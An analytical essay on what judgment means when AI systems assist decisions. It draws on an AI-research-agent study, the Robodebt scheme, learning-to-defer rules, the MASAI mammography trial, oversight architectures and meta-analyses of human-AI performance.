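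The performance account can accommodate much of this, since checking reports against the world, rejecting impossible appearances and revising categories are all things a system can do well or badly. The disagreement is over caring and answering, and either can occur without the other. A nurse may care about a patient without answering to anyone for the decision, and a company spokesman may answer for a decision he doesn't care about. Smith's short statement is mostly about accountability to the world, and much less about accountability to other people.

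### What the AI component can do

The performance account makes the model's status an empirical question, and recent evidence points in different directions depending on the task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in AI research where agents did better than people. In one, agents beat the human baseline at finding faster ways to train a small language model. In another, they beat a limited human comparison at using weak models to train stronger ones. The paper takes these results from the teams that ran the experiments. In each case software could score the outcome, so somebody had already decided what counted as better, just as a bank might already know exactly how bad each kind of error is.

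Kirgis and colleagues studied what happens when nobody has settled that. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar data. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, 3,000 dollars of model use and rented processors for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

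The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after tests on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which its reviewer called a "huge leap".

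The workflow could detect faults in the research but couldn't judge how much each one mattered. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same faults that the human experts later found most damaging. But these faults appeared in long lists alongside minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, although fixing the faults required changing the data or the method.

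This evidence covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. In a repeat of one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways with different supporting software, which makes it less likely that a quirk of the original setup caused the failures. The coauthors disagree about whether the problem was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or getting locked into an early idea. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

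On the performance account, the agents showed only part of what judgment requires, because they did well when someone had set the measure of success and badly when they had to work out what mattered. If a later model wrote papers that the same experts accepted, then on this account we would have to credit it with judgment.

The results are weaker evidence about the commitment account. Smith would expect a reckoning system to win at tasks with a fixed score and struggle with open questions, but so would someone who thought the agents merely needed better training. Some of the agents' behavior looks like deferring to reality. They gave up attractive claims when experiments contradicted those claims, and when a replication seemed to reverse one agent's finding, that agent checked the statistics and found an error. But both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although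 their papers fell short of their own standard. A researcher who cared about the work would probably have kept going. However, the agents also seemed not to understand their time limit, which could explain why they stopped early whether or not they cared.

### Why more evaluation is not more judgment

The agent working on tabular data went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and each round ended in a "Weak Reject". This is a small piece of evidence for Hill's more general claim that abundant machine evaluation does not amount to abundant judgment. Rechecking the hip claim against the same four criteria, or from a summary that left out page nine, would likewise have revealed nothing.

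Automating evaluation might even increase the need for judgment. Suppose the insurer used to check 10,000 of its 100,000 claims each year, and 2 per cent of those raised a question that its rules didn't settle, so someone had to think about 200 claims. If a model now checks every claim and the proportion stays the same, someone has to think about 2,000. If the insurer keeps the same staff, each difficult claim might get a tenth of the attention. Hill presents the increased need for judgment as a deduction, not an established result, and better automation could reduce the number of difficult claims instead.

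These points concern performance, meaning whether anyone notices and weighs what matters. They don't rule out a machine doing this. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might recognise bad research well enough to help train better agents. Their experiment can't confirm this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### Could the model answer for a decision?

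The insurer can ask its model for reasons and get a fluent reply, so the difficult part of answering is holding the model to what it says. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions for being the kind of thing that others can properly hold responsible:

- It is an agent that can make judgments about right and wrong and let them guide its choices.
- It has the information it needs to assess those choices, or reasonable access to it.
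- It has the freedom and control that the choices require.

List sees no conceptual reason why sophisticated robots couldn't meet these conditions one day. The insurer's model might have the information, and it might have enough control if the insurer let it settle claims. It is much harder to establish whether the model makes moral judgments or only produces sentences that express them. There is also a practical problem, because a physician can lose her licence and a company can lose money, but it is unclear what a model could lose. The insurer could protect later patients by no longer using the model, but it would do the same with any faulty equipment, which can't be held responsible.

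Even if a model could answer for itself, the insurer would still be responsible. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, argues that a more capable machine would answer for what it did, but the people who put it to use would still answer for using it. That seems right, because we don't usually think employers stop being responsible when they hire a responsible employee.

### When each person answers for one step

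If the model can't answer for the hip claim, perhaps the people around it can. But they divide the work, and this suggests an argument against finding judgment in the workflow at all:

1. A decision involves judgment only if someone answers for the reasons behind it.
2. In a divided workflow, each person answers only for their own step.
3. So nobody answers for the decision.
4. So the decision involves no judgment.

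The argument fails immediately on the performance account, because a workflow could respond to everything that matters without anyone answering for the result. Someone who holds the commitment account has to examine the argument's steps more closely.

When a decision is split into separate steps, one person's step can be to answer for the whole, so the split alone doesn't show that nobody answers for it. The insurer could make the physician responsible for the reasons behind every denial she signs. It could also answer for the decision as a company, even if none of its employees does.

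The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson still wanted to hold officials personally responsible, according to what each of them contributed and could have known. On his view, the nurse may answer for failing to read page nine, and the policy team for writing a criterion that didn't allow for a sick husband.

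Dividing up responsibility like this runs into a technical problem. Suppose a denial needs approval from two of three reviewers and all three approve it. Each can truthfully say that voting the other way would have changed nothing. List describes a test from legal philosophy that avoids this problem by counting any contribution that was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient to produce the outcome. The nurse's and the physician's approvals were enough together, but neither was enough alone, so both count. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so all three reviewers' approvals count.

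This still doesn't settle who is responsible if the payment was a mistake, since the three assessors approved it through their votes on the premises but all opposed the payment itself. Sometimes, too, everyone's personal share of responsibility adds up to less than the harm seems to call for. List takes an example from Philip Pettit, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company. Yet nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the deaths, because the law required a liable individual.

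List and Pettit argue that the company itself can be responsible, over and above its members. A company can meet the three conditions if it has procedures for asking whether what it does is right and for acting on the answer. List cautions that wanting someone to hold responsible doesn't show that anyone is. When pedestrians are hurt in a freak stampede, for example, there may be nobody responsible. A company differs from a crowd because it has a way of making decisions. List suggests that the state could refuse a licence to a powerful organisation in a high-stakes business unless it shows that it has procedures of this kind for judging its own conduct.

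If List is right, the insurer answers for the hip claim, and the argument fails at the third line. But answering for the claim doesn't mean the insurer exercised judgment about it. The insurer could have asked about the husband, and it answers for the denial partly because it didn't. Something similar can happen with a single person. Walton imagines a recruiter who reviews a model's ranking of job applicants. She can override it, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off. But the model's definition of a "high performer" came from old hiring records, and she never considers whether it is what the firm should want. She is answerable for the decision in the ordinary sense, but she hasn't judged the question it depended on. Walton is an independent researcher who runs an AI company, and his paper is an argument without data or peer review.

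Judgment can also occur without answerability for the decision, as when a nurse judges a claim but can't change the recommendation. A defender of the commitment account could reply that she still answers for her own view, since a colleague could ask why she holds it and show her that she is wrong. That is a fair point, and a more modest version of the account may well be right, in which judging requires standing behind one's own reasons but not answering for what the organisation finally does. Answering for the organisation's decision gives somebody a motive to look at the whole file and gives the patient somebody to challenge, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has judged.

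### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had people, rules, lawyers and responsible ministers, and it still raised debts that people often didn't owe. It ran in several versions from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Its software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the calculation worked. The scheme took a person's income for the year, $Y$, from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the person had reported earning $r_t$ in fortnight $t$, the scheme inferred unreported income of

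$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{Y}{26} - r_t\right).$$

Suppose a casual worker earned 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and claimed benefits in the other 13, when she earned nothing. She reported all of this correctly. Her income for the year was 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having hidden 1,000 dollars in each fortnight on benefits, or 13,000 dollars altogether. It would ask her to prove otherwise and, if she didn't, demand that she repay benefits. The calculation is right only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular earnings.

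In 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission's findings let us ask whether judgment in each component was absent, present but unused, or overruled.

The Robodebt software had no capacity for judgment. The Royal Commission described it as a set of business rules that could not move outside defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Although the department had plenty of staff, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during the online phase, as AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the report. Some of the legal work lacked judgment too. The Royal Commission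 criticises internal legal advice that seems to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income, in a passage reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia. It "seems not to have crossed anyone's mind" that charging a penalty on that basis required strong evidence of a breach.

Elsewhere people judged well, but their judgment didn't change the scheme. The Department of Human Services developed and ran Robodebt, in consultation with the Department of Social Services. In 2014, Social Services obtained legal advice against averaging. A former director there told the Royal Commission that the advice was "black and white", as SBS reported, but a departmental lawyer found no evidence that Social Services had shared it with Human Services before the scheme began. Human Services asked for legal advice three times in 2015 without directly asking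 whether averaging was lawful. Numerous tribunal decisions later rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system to bring significant tribunal cases to senior officials' attention. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, which suggests that what they knew hadn't been getting through either.

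The closest case to overruled judgment is legal advice from 2017 that supported the scheme. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Royal Commission found that the advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports findings that the in-house legal teams were "compromised" more generally. In September 2017, the Social Services team sought advice to justify averaging while people were already questioning its legality.

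The Cabinet committee and the Ombudsman don't fit any of these descriptions, because they judged a false account of the scheme. The proposal that went to the committee in March 2015 didn't mention averaging or the legal obstacle to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal, by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. It also found that Serena Wilson, an official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. In April of that year, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law.

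Robodebt only partly fits what Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls qualification attrition. In this process, analysts, AI systems and managers each do their step competently, but doubts and assumptions drop out as the material passes from one to the next, and the person who authorises the decision never sees them. The legal doubt about averaging did disappear before it reached the Cabinet committee, but partly because an official deceived his colleagues.

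Someone also answered for Robodebt as a whole, since ministers who brought proposals to Cabinet were supposed to take full responsibility for the content and accuracy of the advice in them. But Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in a single portfolio's budget submission, and the committee was meeting for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed with the Royal Commission about Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services. It did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading, and concluded that ministers had to rely on their departments to get through the work. If that is right, the minister was answerable for the decision but had little chance to judge it, like a physician who has to sign forty claims in an afternoon.

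The responsibility assigned to individuals afterwards fell well short of the harm, as it had with the ferry. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct and four had not. It referred neither of the two to prosecutors because it didn't have enough admissible evidence. It agreed that there had been serious maladministration, which isn't the same as corruption. The government, however, cancelled the demands that rested on averaging and announced that it would repay what it had wrongly recovered. The state as a body could repay the money whatever share of the responsibility each official bore, and this is the kind of corporate responsibility that List defends.

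Each account of judgment helps explain what went wrong in Robodebt, though the case doesn't settle which account is correct. On the performance account, the fault was that the scheme as a whole didn't respond to the fact that casual earnings vary, although several people in and around it knew this. The remedy would be to connect those people to the decision. The commitment account helps explain why nobody had connected them. The preface to the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), remarks on how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring that the scheme was legal. Officials who cared about that would have asked the lawyers a direct question in 2015.

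In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law, and the scheme stopped soon afterwards. Lawyers had reached much the same conclusion in 2014. The later advice probably succeeded because it went to people who could no longer ignore it and had the power to stop the scheme.

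## Where can people be placed in a workflow, and what does each place allow?

How much a person's judgment achieves depends on where they are in the workflow, as it did with the legal advice on Robodebt. A person can be placed at roughly eight points, and each determines what they can see and what they can still change. The table uses the health insurer as an example.

| Place | What the person sees | What they can change | What is out of reach |
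|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims and criteria | Past claims, costs, medical guidance | What counts as a good decision | The facts of claims that haven't arrived |
| Judging before seeing the AI's output | The file | Their own conclusion | The criteria |
| Deciding with the output in view | The file and the recommendation | The outcome of this claim | A reading of the file without the recommendation in mind |
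| Approving at the end | A prepared decision, often a summary | Whether it goes out | Options nobody prepared |
| Taking deferred cases | Claims the AI passes on | The outcome of those claims | Every claim the AI kept |
| Auditing samples | Some finished claims | What the insurer knows about its errors | Letters already sent |
| Hearing appeals | Contested claims and the patient's side | The outcome of those claims | Time the patient has spent without care |
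| Changing the system | Patterns across many claims | Criteria, model, thresholds, staffing | Past decisions, unless someone reopens them |

### Before the AI's output

The policy team works furthest from the patient, but its choices affect the most claims, such as how heavily to weigh a wrongful denial. It makes these choices before the claims arrive, so it can't respond to something like the husband's pneumonia. The choices also become harder to reverse once other things depend on them. For example, if a developer trains the model on decisions staff made under the old criteria, rewriting the manual won't by itself change what the model recommends.

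Someone who judges a claim before seeing the AI's output works from the file without a suggested answer. The nurse might write down her conclusion before the software shows her the model's. The insurer then needs a rule for cases where the two disagree. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes such a rule in ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening trial. Two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. Dembrower and colleagues, who ran the trial, found this triple reading superior to the conventional arrangement.

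That design saves no time, because people still read every case in full. But it records what they thought without help, so the insurer could later check whether the AI's recommendations improved their answers.

### With the output in view

More often, the person decides with the recommendation on the screen. The nurse can follow it or override it (reject or change it), but she can't read the file as if she hadn't seen the recommendation. If it lists three criteria the patient meets and one the patient doesn't, the nurse will probably check the fourth and may never wonder whether four criteria were enough. The recommendation could also help her by pointing to a page she would have skipped. Much depends on the strength of her automation bias, which is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence is against it.

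The physician who approves at the end usually has less to work with. She can sign, refuse or send the claim back. In principle, refusing reopens every option, but nobody has telephoned the ward or found out what a visiting nurse would cost. She would have to do that herself, with forty other letters waiting. Deciding and approving can look identical in the insurer's records, since both end with one person's signature on a claim.

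### Which cases should the AI pass on?

In all these arrangements, someone handles every claim. Under deferral, the AI decides some claims and passes the rest to a person. That person can settle the deferred claims but normally doesn't see the ones the AI decided, so the rule for which claims to defer matters a great deal.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the simplest rule to Chow, who studied in 1970 how a classifier's accuracy trades off against the share of cases it rejects. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and passing on a case costs $c$, which is between 0 and 1. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the probability that $y$ is the right answer for a case with recorded features $x$. If the model gives its most probable answer, its chance of being wrong is $1 - \max_y \eta_y(x)$. It should pass on the case when that is more than $c$, or in other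 words when

$$\max_y \eta_y(x) < 1 - c.$$

The model therefore decides a case only if it is at least $1-c$ confident. Suppose it is 85 per cent confident that denying the hip claim is right. If $c$ is 0.1, the claim goes to a person, and if $c$ is 0.2, the model decides it.

Chow's rule doesn't consider who receives the case. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), the rule is a special case of deferral in which whoever receives the case always gets it right. An insurer's staff make mistakes, and they make more on some kinds of claims than on others.

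Learning to defer takes this into account. Madras and colleagues proposed the first framework of this kind in 2018, according to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), by including the human expert's decision in the cost. Let $M$ be the person's answer and $Y$ the right one. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the fewest mistakes result if the model defers when

$$\max_y \eta_y(x) \le P(M = Y \mid X = x).$$

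The model should pass a case to the person if the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about cases like it. If the person's time has a cost $c(x)$, we subtract it from the person's probability of being right before comparing the two. If the person is always right and the cost is constant, this becomes Chow's rule.

The two rules can disagree about which claims to send to a person. Suppose the model is 70 per cent sure of its answer on a claim about a rare heart condition, and the physician gets 60 per cent of such claims right. On a hip claim, the model is 90 per cent sure, but the nurse, who can telephone the ward, gets 97 per cent right. With $c = 0.2$, Chow's rule sends the heart claim to the physician and lets the model decide the hip claim. If staff time costs nothing, learning to defer lets the model decide the heart claim and sends the hip claim to the nurse. *Learning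 to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) shows that when several people are available and all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to follow whoever is most likely to be right, including the model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists later extensions, including deferral for numerical predictions and deferral to a population of experts.

The model has to learn these probabilities from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag use records that contain each case's features, the right answer $y$ and the person's answer $m$. They add "defer", written $\bot$, to the model's possible outputs and train it to minimise

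$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log p_\bot(x),$$

where $p_y(x)$ and $p_\bot(x)$ are the weights that the model puts on the right answer and on deferring. All its weights add up to 1. The first term is smaller when the model puts more weight on the right answer. The second term applies only to cases that the person got right, and it is smaller when the model puts more weight on deferring. If the model is flexible enough and has enough data, minimising this loss reproduces the rule.

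Training a model together with its deferral rule can work better than training the model first and estimating the person's accuracy separately. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases. The person is perfect on the larger group, which is too complicated for a simple model. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one.

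Even a perfectly trained rule depends on what $x$ contains. If the model receives only the claim form, it can't distinguish a patient whose husband is in hospital from one whose husband is at home. It can learn that nurses do well on hip claims generally, perhaps because they phone the ward, but it can't identify the claim they most need to phone about. Training also requires right answers, and the insurer may never find out whether a patient it sent home needed the bed.

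The method also treats a person's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who relies on an AI assistant, checks its work more carefully after some bad suggestions, and relaxes again once it seems reliable. The paper is an argument that draws on a workshop, and it doesn't measure how large such shifts are. But if they happen, a rule trained on last year's decisions may be wrong about how accurate the staff are this year. Accuracy can also change with the number of cases the rule sends to each person.

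### A thousand claims and 840 minutes

In an invented example, an AI makes recommendations on 1,000 insurance claims a day, of which 50 are wrong. The insurer's reviewers have 840 minutes between them to check the recommendations. If they review everything, they catch 20 per cent of the errors. If they review only the 200 claims on which the AI is least certain, which contain 35 of the errors, they have more time for each and catch 60 per cent. Either way, they wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the correct recommendations they see.

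| | Review all 1,000 | Review the 200 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Time per claim | 840 ÷ 1,000 = 0.84 minutes (about 50 seconds) | 840 ÷ 200 = 4.2 minutes |
| Errors the reviewers miss | 80% of 50 = 40 | 40% of 35 = 14 |
| Right answers they overturn | 2% of 950 = 19 | 2% of 165 = 3.3 |
| Errors in claims nobody reviews | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 59 | 32.3 |

Reviewing everything is worse than using the AI's answers unreviewed, because the reviewers correct 10 errors and add 19. The deferral rule explains the difference if $M$ is the answer after review. Across all 1,000 claims, hurried review lowers accuracy from 95 per cent to 94.1 per cent. On the 200 least certain claims, 4.2 minutes of review raises accuracy from 82.5 per cent to about 91 per cent.

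The benefit depends heavily on whether the AI is uncertain about the right claims. Suppose the 200 contain $k$ errors and everything else stays the same. The reviewers remove $0.6k$ errors and add $0.02(200-k)$, which leaves

$$50 - 0.6k + 0.02(200 - k) = 54 - 0.62k.$$

If the AI's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the 200 would contain about 10 errors, and 47.8 wrong decisions would remain, which is hardly better than no review. If the 200 contained six or fewer errors, review would do more harm than good. This could happen if most of the errors were like the hip claim, where the model is confident because it has missed page nine.

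### The MASAI trial

In breast cancer screening, researchers have tested a design that allocates people's time by an AI's score. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system called Transpara determined whether each woman's examination needed one reader or two. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's 2023 safety analysis, describe the procedure:

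1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations that score 1 to 9 go to one radiologist. Those that score 10 go to two, and the second sees the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologists read the images with the risk score in view. If the score is 8 or higher, they then look again with the AI's marks on suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, and can take a difficult case to a consensus meeting. They have instructions to recall the riskiest 1 per cent unless the alarm is obviously false.

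In the safety analysis, 92 per cent of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. The 7 per cent that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. Because cancer is rare, sorting by risk here also sorts by uncertainty. Even among the riskiest 1 per cent of examinations, screening found cancer in only 28 per cent, so "no cancer" was still the more likely answer on average, though much less certain than for the other examinations.

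*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women, 19 of whom were excluded from the analysis. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that missed them, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

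| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it did. It didn't establish a decrease, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported a 12 per cent reduction. There were 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2 per cent.

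The increase in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, in groups of almost the same size, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The additional cancers may include some that the next screening round would have caught and some that would never have harmed the patient. Sánchez points out that the trial's endpoints didn't include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

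MASAI is good evidence that this design can save a lot of reading without missing more cancers. It didn't test letting the AI clear anyone alone, since every examination still went to at least one radiologist. Radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 examinations they read with scores of 1 to 7, which seems to favour leaving those to the AI, but somebody would still need to connect the image with what the patient says. The AI only analysed images, and among women with scores from 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls were for symptoms the women had reported themselves, such as a lump.

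Lång and colleagues let radiologists see the AI's scores because they wanted the scores to influence the reading. They hoped that a high score would make readers more alert and a low one would make them less prone to false alarms. The trial compared the whole package with ordinary double reading, so we can't tell how much the scores, the marks or the second reader each contributed.

In the same programme, the AI could instead replace one of the two radiologists, or staff could see its findings only at the consensus meeting, which might limit automation bias. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective trials. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus the AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. In the Korean AI-STREAM study, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from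 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000. The pooled detection ratio for the three trials is 1.13, but it doesn't describe any arrangement a hospital could adopt, and the review advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

### After the letter has gone out

In the invented example, 15 errors remain in the 800 claims that no reviewer opens. The insurer can look for them by auditing a random sample of finished claims. A daily sample of 50 from those 800 would contain about one error, so over twenty working days the auditors would examine 1,000 claims containing about 19 errors. They could then estimate the error rate, and might notice that several of the patients had a relative who had fallen ill. At 4.2 minutes each, the audits would take up a quarter of the reviewers' time, so the reviewers would correct fewer errors each day in the claims they normally open.

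An appeals panel can hear from the patient's daughter, who knows things that nobody put in the file. It can reverse the denial, but if it meets three weeks after the operation, the fourteen days in which the patient most needed the facility have passed, and the panel may only be able to reimburse what the family spent. Appeals also give a skewed picture of the AI's errors. Patients contest wrongful denials but have no reason to contest wrongful payments, and the sickest patients may not manage to appeal. An insurer that receives few appeals therefore can't conclude that its model is accurate.

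What auditors and panels learn will help later patients only if it reaches someone who can change the criteria, the model, the deferral threshold or the number of staff, or switch the system off. The tribunals that ruled on Robodebt had no such connection to anyone with these powers. Unlike the nurse, a manager who has them sees error rates and trends but no individual patients, so she may not know why the errors happen unless somebody who has read the files tells her.

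### Layers of oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture that connects many of these places. Its task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who do the task with it, and the organisation's rules for doing it. The surrounding oversight layer contains people whose explicit job is to reduce the risks, along with their tools and rules. In one example, a hospital uses AI to detect bleeding in head scans. The clinicians who read scans with the AI's help are in the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift in the AI's performance are in the oversight layer.

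Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer often needs at least three layers of its own:

- **Real-time oversight** changes single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for problems across many cases and changes the AI, the task or the organisation. A developer might notice drift and retrain the model.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining.

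The layers are made up of roles, and one person can hold several. A radiologist may use the AI, override its output on a scan and report that it keeps making the same mistake. The report matters because she can't retrain the model herself. In the hospital example, a governance committee can respond by limiting the AI to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the conditions it gets wrong. At the insurer, a nurse who reads page nine could correct one claim and also alert the policy team. If she couldn't alert the team, she or a colleague would have to catch the same mistake every time it recurred.

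Two of the insurer's places fit the architecture less neatly. The task layer includes the task's goals, so the policy team that writes the criteria is partly doing the task and partly overseeing it. The appeals panel changes individual outcomes, as real-time oversight does, but by the time it acts, the decision may already have done harm.

The architecture came out of a 2025 research seminar. Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on it in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. When they wrote down the roles in the hiring case, they found that responsibility could become diffused between two official overseers. This suggests that the template helps people find gaps in a design, but nobody has yet shown that organisations using it make fewer harmful decisions.

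### Is there a loop?

People often describe all these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase hides what the person does. They contrast two meanings of "loop". In a control loop, such as a remotely operated robot's, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the motors, and the sensors register the result. A person in that loop can see what each instruction did and correct it. But when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", that person only receives information and usually isn't expected to act on it. An organisation can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a person has control when they only have information. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

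They also argue that most decision systems contain no loop, because the outcome doesn't normally return to where the information came from. They make an exception for systems that keep learning from people's feedback, but note that such feedback is meant to train the system, not oversee it.

The objection is right about the insurer's physician, who signs a denial and may never hear how the patient got on. It is less convincing about whole workflows. Gaube and colleagues deliberately model oversight as a control loop, in which overseers monitor the task, intervene and then watch what happens. The insurer has such a loop if the panel's reversals lead the policy team to rewrite its criteria and the team then checks whether reversals fall, though this takes months and runs across many claims. An insurer can have a human in the loop who must sign every claim and still lack this control loop.

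Wilson and colleagues prefer to describe who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. On the hip claim, the physician sees a form and a recommendation. She can stop the letter before it goes out, but she can't authorise a visiting nurse. "Human in the loop" would still describe her if she had page nine, an hour to think and the authority to pay for whatever the patient needed.

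## When do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

The physician would probably decide better with page nine, an hour to think and the authority to pay for a visiting nurse. Whether the model's recommendation also helps is less clear. Suppose the insurer reviews claims whose right answer later became clear, and finds that the physician alone would have been right on 70 per cent, the model alone on 85 per cent, and the physician with the model's recommendation on 80 per cent.

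The rise from 70 to 80 is augmentation, which means people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy is a stricter standard, because people with AI must also do better than the AI alone. The physician and the model together don't meet it, because the insurer would have been right more often if it had sent out the model's recommendations without review.

If the law requires a physician to decide every denial, augmentation is the useful comparison, since the insurer can't do without her. If the insurer is free to let the model decide, only synergy would show that involving her makes the decisions more accurate. Many studies, including the MASAI trial of breast screening, can't show synergy because they never test the AI alone.

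### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as language models. The experiments measured accuracy, speed, creative quality and other things, so the analysis needed a common unit. It used Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores:

$$g = J \times \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average without AI}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

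The factor $J$ is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. Suppose physicians average 70 points on a test without AI and 75.3 with it, with a standard deviation of 10. In a large sample, $g$ would be 0.53. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average physician with AI does better than about 70 per cent of physicians without it.

That is also the average the analysis found for augmentation, across 1,955 such comparisons. But only 171 comparisons, from 54 experiments, also included the AI working alone. In those, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the people alone or the AI alone ($g$ = −0.35).

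The same team had found this pattern in an earlier analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The two analyses share almost no studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
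| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. On average, people working with AI have done better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and generative AI hasn't changed that.

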